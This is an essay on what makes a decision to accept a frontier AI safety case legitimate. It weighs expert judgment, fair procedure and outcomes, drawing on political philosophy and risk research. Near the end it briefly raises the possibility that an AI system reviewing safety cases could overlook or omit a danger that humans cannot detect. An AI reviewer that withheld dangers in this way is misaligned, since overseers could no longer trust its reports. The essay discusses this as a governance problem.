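# What makes a decision to accept a frontier AI safety case legitimate: expert judgment, fair procedure or good outcomes

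## What it means to accept a frontier AI safety case

A safety case is an organised argument that draws on evidence to show that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms. Researchers, governments and some AI companies now want developers to write them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose AI systems. To accept a safety case is to decide, on the strength of its argument, to go ahead with a step such as starting a training run or releasing a model to the public. Whoever has the power to make that decision accepts some risk, because safeguards never remove all of it, and most of the people who bear the remaining risk had no part in the decision. People disagree about whether the legitimacy of such a decision depends on the quality of the expert judgment behind it, on whether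 those affected had a fair say, or on how things turn out.

The British nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases, in 1965, eight years after the Windscale reactor fire. Offshore oil and the railways followed after major accidents in the late 1980s (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). The regulator sets a safety goal, and the operator, who knows the plant best, has to show how the plant meets it. This arrangement suits industries that change too fast for anyone to write detailed rules, which is much of its appeal for AI. But Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt safety cases because the method looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works, and that preparing one can become a paperwork exercise.

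### Four parts and three steps

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, set out how the practice would carry over to frontier AI, drawing on several earlier suggestions. A safety case on their account has four parts:

- The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds: which system, who can use it and how, with which safeguards, for how long.
- The objectives say what "safe enough" means.
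- The arguments break each objective down into smaller claims that together imply it.
- The evidence consists of observable facts that support those claims, such as test results, expert surveys and records of company procedure.

They also sketch an example safety case for a language model with a trillion parameters, which anyone with a free online account can use. A second AI system flags suspected misuse to staff. The developer argues that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, because its capabilities fall below a list of dangerous levels. The evidence includes the developer's own evaluations, a report by outside testers who attacked the system to find its weak points, and expert advice on where the dangerous levels lie. The case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and tools, after which the developer must write a new one.

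Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument, and they expected it to eventually fail as systems grew more capable. A developer would then have to argue that safeguards contain the system, that the system reliably refrains from causing harm, or that other AI systems have verified its safety. In 2024 they knew of no well-established methods for supporting any of those claims.

The developer produces the safety case, a reviewer judges whether the argument holds, and a decider accepts or rejects it. The reviewer checks that the smaller claims imply the objective, weighs the evidence for each, and may rerun some of the tests. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing. The reviewer and decider may be the same body, such as a regulator that examines the case and then grants the licence. A single company can also handle the whole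 process, with one team writing the case, another reviewing it and senior management deciding. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a few AI developers have begun to use safety cases under their own policies and for particular risks, though the methods for constructing them are still at an early stage.

### Two judgments in one decision

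Buhl and colleagues give an example objective that defines unacceptable risk, purely for illustration, as a probability of at least one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Anyone who accepts a safety case with this objective judges both that the evidence shows the risk is below the limit and that a risk just below the limit is tolerable.

Nobody can establish a probability as low as one in ten million per year from an operating record alone. If each year of operation carries the same independent probability $p$ of disaster, the chance of $n$ years without one is $(1-p)^n$. Ruling out $p = 10^{-7}$ with 95% confidence would therefore take about $3/p$, or thirty million, years of operation without a disaster. The figure has to rest instead on an argument built from models of how an attacker might use the system, capability tests and expert estimates,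 and a reviewer who accepts it is mostly vouching for that reasoning. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is surely much larger than one in ten million.

Suppose everyone agrees that the evidence is good and the true probability is nine in a hundred million, just under the limit. Whether anyone should accept that risk is still an open question. The limit does not cap how many people the event could kill. At a probability of one in ten million a year, an event that would kill 1,000 people comes to one expected death every ten thousand years, while one that would kill a hundred million comes to ten expected deaths every year. The limit also applies to one system at a time, so twenty systems just under it could together carry a risk of nearly two in a million a year. And it does not specify who would die, whether the model's paying users or people who have never heard of it. More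 testing of the model would not settle whether to accept the risk, because that depends on how much danger some people may expose others to, and in return for what.

In older industries, at least some limits on tolerable risk are public. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The regulator sets that limit, not individual companies. British nuclear practice treats a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Frontier AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards and usually have no probability of harm attached. Whoever chooses a threshold still makes a judgment about tolerable risk, but outsiders cannot tell from the threshold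 how much risk that person was willing to accept.

Buhl and colleagues expect regulators to set the objectives in most regulated settings. Where the developer chooses the objectives, they want reviewers to assess that choice. This is sensible, but it asks people who are qualified to judge capability tests to also judge what risks strangers should have to bear. Whether different people can make these two judgments is disputed.

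### Having standing and seeming to have it

*Legitimacy*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy, defines legitimacy in terms of an organisation's standing to exercise its authority and power. For a safety case, normative legitimacy is the decider's moral standing to make the decision for other people. Perceived legitimacy is those people's belief that the decider has that standing. Social scientists can measure this belief with surveys and experiments, but a survey cannot show that it is true.

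Perceived legitimacy can differ from actual legitimacy, since the public may trust a company that has no right to decide for it or distrust a regulator that has that right. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, writes about perceived legitimacy and warns against treating good performance as a substitute for it. He points out that social media companies gave people far wider access to an audience, yet the public still came to question why a handful of firms should set the terms of speech. Similarly, a safety audit can show that a system behaves well without showing that its developer had the right to decide what standard it should meet.

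On some accounts, legitimacy also differs from correctness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) reports John Rawls's view that institutions can be legitimate but unjust, because legitimacy is a weaker requirement than justice. If something similar holds for safety cases, a person with the right to decide on them can accept a bad one without losing that right. Others would say that a decision is not legitimate if its result is bad enough.

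### Exposing people to risk without commanding them

Philosophers developed most theories of legitimacy to explain when people ought to obey a state, which backs its commands with force and claims that they ought to be obeyed. Joseph Raz argues that an authority is legitimate over a person if she is likely to act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by relying on her own judgment. This is hard to apply to a company that accepts its own safety case, because the company commands nobody. Someone on another continent who would die if the safeguards failed has received no order to obey.

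People object to being exposed to risk, not only to being harmed, so the ordinary ethics of harm and the courts may not be enough to judge a decision to accept a safety case without a concept of legitimacy. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) open *Dominating Risk Impositions* with residents of Chandler, Arizona, who in 2018 threw rocks at self-driving cars on trial in their neighbourhood and slashed the cars' tyres. No one had ordered the residents to do anything, but they feared that the cars were making their streets unsafe, and one car had nearly hit a local man's ten-year-old son. Many philosophers would take the complaint seriously. Smith (2024) observes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that many accept a right not to be put at risk of harm by others, in addition to the right not to be harmed by them.

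A right not to be put at risk is notoriously hard to define. Almost everything people do puts someone else at some risk, so an absolute right would forbid driving to work. It also needs explaining why we should ask whether an AI company has the standing to impose risk, when nobody asks that of a motorist driving past a school.

A legislature, not the motorist, decides how dangerous driving may be, through speed limits, licences and drink-driving laws, and people can and do question its standing to decide. A company that writes its own objective and then accepts its own safety case both runs the risk and decides how much of it everyone else must bear. Deciding that for others is close to making a rule, even if it looks like a product launch from inside the company. Abiri makes a parallel point about private firms whose power affects the public at large. Court-like procedures, such as the Oversight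 Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, can make the use of that power less arbitrary, but they do not justify the firm's having it. The parallel is closest where the people exposed cannot opt out, as with any catastrophe that reaches beyond a product's users.

So the duty to obey does not carry over to safety cases, but a version of the duty not to interfere does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, who write about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, include in legitimacy the idea that people have moral reasons not to interfere when others comply with an institution's rules. If the acceptance of a safety case is legitimate, the decider was morally permitted to make it, and people who think it mistaken have a reason not to obstruct it by force, for example by slashing tyres as people did in Chandler, though they may protest,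 lobby or sue. When the decider is a government regulator, it both commands the developer and exposes the public to whatever it lets through.

### Three simple answers

A hypothetical case shows how the rival accounts differ. A company has built a model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus. In its safety case, the company argues that safeguards keep the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The example considers three ways the model might come to be released.

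- **The secret review.** The company hires the best specialists available. They test the safeguards for months, conclude that the claim is true, and are right. Nobody outside the building learns that the review took place. No harm follows.
- **The mistaken vote.** Everyone who would be exposed gets the same information, an open debate and an equal vote. The majority misreads the evidence and accepts the case. The safeguards fail and thousands die.
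- **The reckless release.** The chief executive signs without reading the case. The safeguards barely work, but by luck nobody ever misuses the model, and it speeds up the development of several vaccines.

On the epistemic view, a decision is legitimate when it rests on judgment that is likely to be correct. The idea goes back at least to Plato, who wanted those who know best to rule. By this standard, the secret review was legitimate and the other two releases were not, since neither the voters nor the chief executive judged the evidence well. The view is attractive because whether a safeguard works doesn't depend on how many people voted for it. But it is hard to explain, on this view, why knowing more about a danger entitles someone to accept it on another person's behalf.

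On the procedural view, a decision is legitimate when it was reached fairly, with a proper say for those affected. In the pure form of this view, only the procedure matters, so any decision a fair process produces is legitimate. By this standard, only the mistaken vote is legitimate. Defenders of the pure form argue that people will always disagree about what counts as a good result, so the only thing left to appeal to is a fair way of settling the disagreement. This argument is more convincing about how much risk to tolerate than about whether the safeguards work, which the voters got wrong. The pure form also implies that the decision remains legitimate even after the deaths, and that the harmless secret review was illegitimate.

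On the outcome view, a decision or institution is legitimate when its results are good. Jeremy Bentham held a similar view of laws, tying their legitimacy to the happiness of the citizens. If each release is judged separately, the secret review and the reckless release are legitimate and the vote is not. If the one-in-ten-million disaster had happened after the secret review, the release would still be legitimate on the epistemic view, because the specialists' judgment was just as good, but it would be illegitimate on the outcome view. A defender of the outcome view who dislikes giving credit for luck can instead judge the institution over many decisions, since a chief executive who signs safety cases unread is unlikely to keep a good record for long. But a record takes time to build, and whoever decides on a release has to act before its results are known.

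## The view that legitimacy comes from sound expert judgment

On the epistemic view, the decision should rest on the judgment of the few people who can spot a mistake, because people may die if the decision is wrong. Whether a safeguard stops a novice from getting usable instructions for a virus is a matter of fact, but most people cannot check it, because that takes access to the model, training in microbiology and weeks of testing.

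This explains whose judgment to want, but not why that judgment should bind anyone else. The best-known attempt to explain why it should comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz.

### Raz's service conception and a review panel

Raz thought that an authority must justify itself by serving the people under it. Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, set two main conditions, which Placani (2021) restates in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The "normal justification thesis" requires that following the authority helps people act better on reasons they already have. The "independence condition" requires that getting the matter right is more important than deciding for oneself.

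Unlike a company that accepts its own safety case, a review panel can have authority over someone. Suppose that outside specialists can forbid the release of a model that might help a novice make a virus. They then have authority over the company's chief executive, and the account applies to her.

1. She already has reasons that bear on the release. She must not expose people to a serious chance of death, and she has some reason to release a model that would speed up medical research. The panel has to decide mainly on those reasons, and not on what a verdict would do for its members' careers.
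2. She can release models whenever she judges them safe enough, or only when the panel does. If following the panel leads to fewer or less serious mistakes, it meets the normal justification thesis. The comparison covers many decisions, so one wrong verdict does not end the panel's authority.
3. Some choices, such as whom to marry, are ones people should make for themselves even if they choose badly. Whether a filter blocks dangerous instructions is not like that, so the panel meets the independence condition too.
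4. The panel's verdict now replaces her own weighing of the evidence, much as a court's ruling closes a case. If she treated a rejection as one more consideration, next to the launch date and her engineers' confidence, she would overrule the panel whenever she felt sure enough, including when she was wrong.
5. She has to be able to know that the panel meets these conditions.

Placani doubts that people can satisfy the last requirement. The normal justification thesis may give the chief executive only a reason to act as if the panel were legitimate, not a reason to believe that it is. This difference hardly matters to the people at risk, as long as she complies. Placani also worries that someone may have no common scale for comparing getting a decision right with making it herself, and that worry is more serious here.

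People outside the company have reason to resist a dangerous release and to leave a safe one alone, and a good expert panel can guide them better than their own guesses would. Few of them have much interest in deciding personally whether the evidence shows that the risk is below the limit, but they may well want a say in where the limit is set, even if experts would choose better. Raz's argument therefore supports the panel's authority over the evidence more strongly than its authority over the limit. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* goes further and rejects the normal justification thesis altogether as a test for political authorities.

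### A right to competent deciders

While Raz starts from the person who has to follow a decision, the philosopher Jason Brennan starts from the person who may suffer from it. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), Brennan argues for a competence principle, under which people who impose a high-stakes decision on others by force must be competent and reasonable, and must make the decision in a competent and reasonable way. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics illustrates this with a jury that convicts a woman because she is Romanian. Such a jury has no authority over her, and there would most likely be a retrial. Presumably the same is true even if she did commit the crime.

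Brennan uses the principle to argue against universal suffrage, because it gives incompetent voters power over everyone else. Extending the principle from juries to elections is questionable, since a court can screen twelve jurors far more easily than a state can screen millions of voters. A review panel is much more like a jury than an electorate is, because it is small, hears evidence on a defined question and makes a decision that could lead to deaths.

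The principle covers decisions backed by force, and a company does not force anyone when it releases a model. But the convicted woman objects largely to careless people deciding what would happen to her, and someone exposed to a dangerous model can make the same objection. If the principle extends that far, a chief executive who signs a safety case without reading it violates it, even if by luck no one is harmed. The principle does not settle who should decide when a regulator, a university panel and the company's own safety team are all competent.

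### Public fear and insulated experts

Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, wanted to protect competent regulators from political pressure. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), he argued that the American public overestimates some dangers, Congress responds with rigid laws, and agencies that are unsure of the science write overcautious rules, which do nothing to calm the public. One of his examples is a lawsuit over a waste site in New Hampshire. A further clean-up costing about $9 million would have made it safe for children to eat small amounts of the soil on 245 days a year instead of 70, but the site was a swamp where no children played. Breyer proposed a small corps of career civil servants with experience of several agencies, protection from day-to-day politics, and enough authority to shift effort from small risks to large ones.

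Breyer's examples mostly concern too much caution. A panel that ignores public alarm may still give in to a company that wants a dangerous system accepted, so panels judging safety cases need insulation from industry at least as much as from the public. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* in April 2026, after Anthropic had held back its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. He argues that a single licensing body could not cover all the risks of frontier AI and would attract political pressure from both the industry and its opponents. He would have a network of private expert organisations inspect the companies and verify their safety claims. Ball thinks that concentrating expert power, which Breyer wanted to do in order to protect it, is part of the danger.

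Breyer's case depends on the public being wrong about risk. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarized studies in which people rated the riskiness of activities and technologies. Laypeople gave high ratings to dangers they dreaded, meaning those that seemed uncontrollable, could kill many people at once or fell on people who had not chosen them. Unfamiliarity also shaped their perceptions, for instance when a danger was new, invisible or slow to show its effects. Experts' ratings followed expected yearly deaths more closely. Out of thirty activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth. An AI catastrophe would presumably score high on both dread and unfamiliarity.

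The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concluded in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that much public fear is mistaken and that experts should correct it. According to the Cultural Cognition Project (2016), he blamed public conflict over risk on quick, intuitive thinking. He proposed moving as much power as possible to politically insulated agencies, whose staff could be expected to think slowly and deliberately.

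Slovic himself did not accept this conclusion. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2006), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues replied that people's fears also express their values. The lead author, the law professor Dan Kahan, had already described Sunstein's picture in *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (Balkinization, 2005) as the "irrational weigher" model, in which people try to weigh costs against benefits and do it badly. On the rival account, people's ideas about how society should work shape what they find dangerous, so someone who distrusts big business will more readily believe that its products are unsafe. Expert cost-benefit analysis, on this account, not only corrects mistakes but also separates the law from ordinary people's ideas of a good society.

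Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, answered that this "cultural cognition" itself results from the limits of human reasoning. People pick up beliefs about danger from those around them, and those beliefs can be false. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, responded that cultural outlook also affects experts' assessments, and that nobody committed to democracy can simply dismiss the public's assessments.

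A later experiment by Kahan and co-authors, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, grew out of this dispute and bears on Sunstein's faith in deliberate thinking. Participants interpreted a small table of numbers, presented either as results from a skin cream trial or as data from cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream version. On the gun ban version, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more than the least numerate. The participants were ordinary Americans, not specialists working in their own field, so a review panel might not split in this way. But the result makes it harder to assume that careful reasoners will be impartial.

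For safety cases, both sides have a point. Someone whose distrust of a company leads her to think its filter fails is mistaken if the filter works. But some of the reasons people dread a danger are also good reasons to accept less of it. Many people would say on reflection that it matters whether a disaster could kill millions at once, or whether the victims could have opted out, and an objective stated only in expected deaths leaves out both. Kahan and colleagues suggest that the best defence of Sunstein's programme may be that technical analysis keeps the law out of a divisive fight over whose vision of society should win. That may be a good reason to let experts decide, but it doesn't depend on the experts being right, so it gives little support to the epistemic view.

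### What reviewers would need

In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) defines expertise as judging a particular matter more reliably than others do. By this definition, a microbiologist who is an expert on whether a model's instructions would produce a virus may not be an expert on whether 500 test attacks support a claim about millions of users. A panel needs competence in every important step of a safety case, and at least one member who can judge how the steps fit together.

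Its members also need to be independent of the developer, because reviewers who hope for another contract have a reason unrelated to safety to accept the case. They should be reasonably independent of one another too, since five people who learned the same testing method in the same laboratory may in effect offer only one opinion. And they need access to the model, to the safeguards as users will meet them, and to all the test results, including those from tests that went badly, so that they aren't just judging the developer's summary.

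Finally, others must be able to check the panel's record, or nobody can tell whether following the panel's judgment leads to fewer mistakes. An absence of catastrophes is weak evidence, because even a careless panel could go years without one. Reviewers can instead record smaller predictions that can soon be checked, such as how long outside attackers will take to get past a filter. Whether today's AI safety experts meet these requirements is an empirical question.

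A checkable record matters in the hypothetical secret review, where the specialists were right but nobody outside the company knew of them. On the simplest epistemic view, their decision was legitimate, but on Raz's account this is less clear. The chief executive may have had good grounds to trust her specialists, but the public could not follow the guidance of a panel it did not know existed.

### "What makes you boss?"

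A panel could have all these qualities and still lack the right to decide. The philosopher David Estlund made this point in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, who was sympathetic to giving economists more power over policy. Estlund argues that knowing better doesn't give someone a right to rule, and he asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even if Catholics were right about what the law should be, few people would conclude that Catholics may therefore rule everyone else. Estlund thinks the inference is no better when the experts are economists.

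Estlund thinks expertise can justify authority only if a wide range of reasonable people, many of them mistaken about other things, could accept the claim to expertise. He doubts that any claim to political expertise would meet this condition. Educated people, for example, might share a trait that distorts their moral judgment and that nobody has thought to check for. Reasonable people could similarly doubt reviewers of AI safety cases, who may have spent their careers in the companies they review, or may be unusually excited by the technology or unusually afraid of it.

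Caplan pointed out that a majority also bosses people. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed that some bosses are legitimate and denied only that knowing best makes them legitimate. Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test seemed very close to a circular defence of democracy. Another difficulty, Viehoff reports, is that nobody has found a principled way to separate the reasonable views from the rest.

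Brennan's reply concedes more to Estlund. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes him agreeing that a nutritionist may not force a diet on anyone, however good it would be for them. He claims only that incompetence is a reason to deny people power over others. On that principle, a careless chief executive should not have the power to accept a safety case, but the best expert has no better claim to that power than a competent official.

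A panel that can only reject safety cases needs less standing than one that can accept them. Stopping a company from endangering other people's lives is easier to justify than making the nutritionist's client eat well, since he risks only his own health. Accepting a safety case exposes the public to the remaining risk. A wrong rejection could still do harm, for example by delaying a medicine.

Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, raises another problem with basing authority on expertise, which is that the available options may depend on who decides. A slightly poor choice from a good set of options can be better than the best choice from a bad set. A company's specialists might choose perfectly between releasing a model now and adding another filter first. A legislature might be worse at judging the filter, but it could also restrict who gets access or require the company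 to insure against disaster.

### Recognising the expert

Viehoff grants that some people know better than others about politics, and he does not rely on Estlund's appeal to what reasonable people could accept. He bases his objection on the reasoning behind Raz's account. Expert authority is supposed to make up for other people's poor judgment, but it can do that only if those people are better at recognising the expert than at judging the matter themselves. Usually they must be quite a bit better, because experts also make mistakes.

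A simple calculation, which is not Viehoff's own, shows when deferring pays. Suppose that a layperson judges safety correctly with probability $p$, a real expert with probability $e$ and a false expert with probability $f$. If the layperson picks the real expert with probability $q$, deferring gives more right answers when

$$qe + (1-q)f > p.$$

Let $p$ be 0.6 and $e$ be 0.9. If the false expert is always wrong, $q$ has to exceed two thirds, so the layperson must indeed be better at spotting experts than at judging safety. If the false expert is right 40% of the time, $q$ only has to exceed 0.4. How demanding Viehoff's condition is therefore depends on how often the false expert is right. This measure can make a false expert look better than he is, though, because it ignores how harmful his mistakes are. A consultant who calls every system safe is right about all the safe ones, but each of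 his mistakes lets a dangerous one through.

Political authority also has to cover nearly everyone, so most people would need to recognise the same expert. People can often do this for practical skills, since someone who cannot make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits. But they can judge a moral expert's record only by their own considered moral views, so people whose views differ will pick different experts. Signs such as freedom from bias are easier to agree on, but too many people show them for them to identify a single expert.

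People could instead follow whoever holds a certain title, without asking why the title deserves respect. Viehoff expects this to go wrong, because the title's benefits would attract people who lack the skill, and existing titleholders would have little reason to tighten the entry requirements. An accreditation scheme for AI auditors could decay in this way. This would be less likely if a regulator outside the scheme could withdraw accreditation, a safeguard Viehoff thinks politics usually lacks.

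How far this counts against a review panel depends on what the panel decides. Viehoff objects to an authority that claims the final word on what people should do, all things considered. He contrasts this with a doctor on a plane who directs a passenger through a resuscitation. The doctor needs to know how to save a life, but need not judge better than the passenger whether there is a duty to save it. Viehoff also exempts a government's chief scientist whose instructions help citizens carry out a democratically imposed duty to limit infection. A panel that checks a system against a publicly set risk threshold is in much the same position as the chief scientist, but if it also chooses the threshold, it is claiming moral expertise and Viehoff's objection applies in full.

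Viehoff also allows for appointing experts to offices that have authority on other grounds, for example because a legislature created them. The public then benefits from a reliable official even if it cannot tell that she is reliable, as long as the people who appoint her can.

They are often novices themselves. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), asked how a novice can have good grounds for believing one of two experts who disagree. Imagine a minister who hears from one specialist that a model's safeguards will hold and from another that they will not. Goldman identified five kinds of evidence that she could use:

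- She can listen to the two argue and notice whether one of them fails to answer the other's objections, although a quick talker may simply sound better.
- She can find out how many other specialists agree with each, but extra names add little if they are only repeating one another.
- She can look at credentials and at what other experts think of the two.
- She can ask who pays them and what else might bias them.
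- She can compare how often each has been right before.

Past success is especially useful because a novice can sometimes check it without understanding the method. Someone who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the eclipse comes on the predicted day. Few claims in a safety case can be checked this way. Nobody can observe that the yearly probability of a disaster is below one in ten million. The minister can observe that attackers took a week to defeat a filter that one specialist had called robust, and after enough such results she would know whom to believe about filters. She would learn much less from them about whom to believe on the probability of a disaster.

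Viehoff thinks there is more reason to be optimistic that laypeople can recognise experts on scientific matters than on moral ones. But he warns that someone determined enough can make the signs laypeople rely on unreliable, and suggests that climate change denial may work like this. A company with a valuable release at stake could hire credentialed specialists to dispute an unfavourable review, and the minister would again face experts who disagree.

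Assessing the reviewers would be even harder if they were AI systems, a possibility that Buhl and colleagues raised. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) discusses superintelligent AI that governs, not AI that reviews safety cases, but part of his argument applies here. He reads Raz as saying that people need not understand an authority's reasoning as long as they can assess its record, and he argues that a large enough gap in ability could prevent even that. The minister could still check whether an AI reviewer's predictions about filters came true, but she might have no way to tell whether it had overlooked, or left out, a danger that no human would think to look for.

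## The view that legitimacy comes from fair procedure and participation

Suppose a panel of reviewers never missed a flaw in a safety case. Someone exposed to the remaining risk could still complain that nobody had consulted her. On the procedural view, failing to consult her can be enough to make the decision illegitimate. Defenders of the view have to explain why consultation matters when it doesn't improve the decision.

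### An equal say that people can see

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, starts from the claim that a just society advances everyone's interests equally. People disagree about what this involves, often even after hearing each other out. The parent of a sick child might accept a small risk of catastrophe for faster medical research. A neighbour might think that no company should risk her life, whatever the benefit. Neither is unreasonable, and no test of the model would show which is right.

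Christiano thinks that both have a fundamental interest in having their judgments about justice respected. A decider who privately gave their interests equal weight would not satisfy that interest, because the neighbour would see only somebody else's opinion imposed on her. People must be able to see that their society treats them as equals, which Christiano calls public equality. When they disagree about policy, society can achieve this by giving each of them an equal say. According to *Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say* (2020), the argument also relies on the limits of human cognition, since even someone who sincerely tries to weigh everyone's interests equally may favour her own. The specialists in the hypothetical secret review may have given a stranger's life its full weight, but the stranger could not have known that.

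An equal say also gives the losing side a reason to accept the result. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff (2014) tries to justify a reply that citizens might give to someone who asks why she should obey a democratic law: everyone had an equal say, and by disobeying she fails to respect their equality. Someone who sabotages a data centre after losing a fair vote on a release treats her judgment as worth more than everyone else's. A chief executive who decided alone cannot give a saboteur that reply, though she may have others.

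Christiano thinks an equal say is most clearly just in a "common world", where nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with nearly all of everyone else's, so people have roughly equal stakes. A virus that could kill anybody brings people's stakes closer to equal than most policies do, though a single danger does not create a common world. The stakes are much less equal if a coding assistant might leak its customers' data, so giving everyone the same vote would be harder to defend. Who counts as affected is a separate dispute.

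Christiano's argument concerns disagreements about justice and the common good. Whether a filter stops nine attacks in ten is a factual question, so his argument supports an equal say over the risk threshold much more strongly than an equal say over the test results.

### What, how and who

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar asks three questions about people who hold power over others: what they use it for, how they use it, and why they should be the ones to hold it. A chief executive who accepts her own company's safety case might have a good answer to the first question, because the model's benefits might justify the remaining risk.

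The "how" question is about procedural legitimacy. Lazar wants clear limits on power, rules that people know in advance, consistent treatment of similar cases, and real ways to challenge decisions and replace the people who make them. A company would fail this test if it loosened its risk threshold the same week its new model exceeded that threshold, and outsiders could not contest the change.

The "who" question is about proper authority. Lazar thinks this authority must come from the people subject to the power, through democratic procedures, and that neither competence nor good procedure can substitute for it. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) uses the same example as Abiri, Meta's Oversight Board, which Lazar thinks lacks authority to govern because Meta created it unilaterally.

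Lazar also argues that authority has to be public. He imagines a town that has a computer secretly pick 100 litter constables and keep no record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. He cannot show that the town appointed him, so Lazar concludes that the town failed to give him authority. Similarly, people exposed to an AI system need some way to find out who accepted its safety case and who gave that person the right to do so. They don't need every technical detail, but by Lazar's standard a reasonably competent citizen should be able to determine whether the right people are using power in the right way.

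He applies these standards most strictly to power that people use to govern, which means settling, implementing and enforcing the norms of an institution or community. A company that sets its own risk threshold comes close to governing, even if it only sells a product.

Lazar asks on what basis AI labs think they are democratically authorised to pursue such a disruptive technology. Labs could point to their users' agreement to the terms of service, but Lazar notes that people cannot consent on behalf of others who bear the costs, and a catastrophe could kill people who had never used the product. Labs could also point to the elected legislature that allows them to operate. Lazar favours regulation, but he doubts that a legislature can authorise power over people it does not represent, and AI systems affect people in many countries.

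Some executives seem to justify their authority by the importance of their work. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines essays by the heads of AI companies about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. It concludes that they present the technology as a private achievement so significant that it justifies private authority over how it is governed. In South Korea, by contrast, the state, which is formally accountable, promoted nuclear energy as a path to national development. If Lazar is right, the technology's importance is a reason to require the companies to have more authorisation.

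He does accept that unaccountable power may be justified in a grave emergency, when nothing less objectionable would achieve the same end. A lab might argue that it has to act quickly, before a reckless competitor does. It would then have to show that it had no time to submit its safety case to a public body.

### Five kinds of participation

A company and its critics can both say that they favour public participation and mean quite different things:

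- In a vote, everyone entitled to take part helps settle the matter, and each ballot counts equally. A country could hold a referendum on how much risk from AI to allow.
- Under representation, people elect someone to decide for them and can later remove her. A legislature could set the risk threshold, or a minister could accept or reject safety cases.
- In a consultation, the decider asks people for their views and remains free to ignore them.
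- A randomly selected citizens' panel is a small group, chosen by lot, that hears evidence, discusses it and then makes a recommendation or a decision.
- A right of appeal lets someone challenge a decision and have it reconsidered, preferably by someone other than the original decider.

*On Having an Equal Say* compares an expert witness with a jury. The witness may determine the verdict in practice, but only the jurors make it, because only they have recognised power to decide. Without protection from illicit influence, the jurors would have that power in name only. By this standard, people who take part in a consultation may influence the decision, as a witness does, but they have no share in making it.

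A vote passes the test most easily. Representation gives people an equal say over who decides, and a citizens' panel gives them at most an equal chance of being chosen to decide. A panel that can only make recommendations is a well-informed consultation. The force of an appeal doesn't depend on how many people support it, so one researcher with a good argument could reopen a decision that most people supported.

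It isn't feasible to hold a referendum on every new model, so votes and elections are better suited to deciding how much risk is tolerable, a standard that can stay fixed across many releases. Appeals and citizens' panels can deal with particular safety cases.

### A fair process without a vote

In the early 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin began to study how American health organisations set priorities and limits. They drew on these studies, and on philosophy and political science, to propose a framework for fair decisions, according to *Accountability for Reasonableness in Tanzania* (2007). A health service cannot pay for everything, and people reasonably disagree about how much priority to give the worst off, or whether small benefits to many can outweigh a large benefit to a few. Some countries asked national commissions to write principles for such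 choices, but Daniels reports in *Accountability for reasonableness* (2000) that critics found the results too general and unclear to use. He proposed that people who cannot agree on principles might still agree on a fair process.

The framework influenced how NICE, the body that advises the British health service on which treatments to fund, takes social values into account. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, also report its use in Canada, New Zealand and Sweden. None of the framework's four conditions requires a vote. Accepting a safety case resembles rationing, because some people may lose from a decision that others make and no agreed principle settles it. But accepting a safety case is harder to justify, because people exposed to an AI system may get nothing from it, while patients who lose out still belong to a health system that will pay for other treatments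 they need.

Daniels and Sabin want the grounds for a decision to be fully public. For a safety case, the decision-maker would publish the risk threshold, the main steps of the argument, the reviewers' doubts, and her reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. Abiri recommends stable public rules with a log of every change. Outsiders could then see whether a company had relaxed a rule just before the rule would have constrained it.

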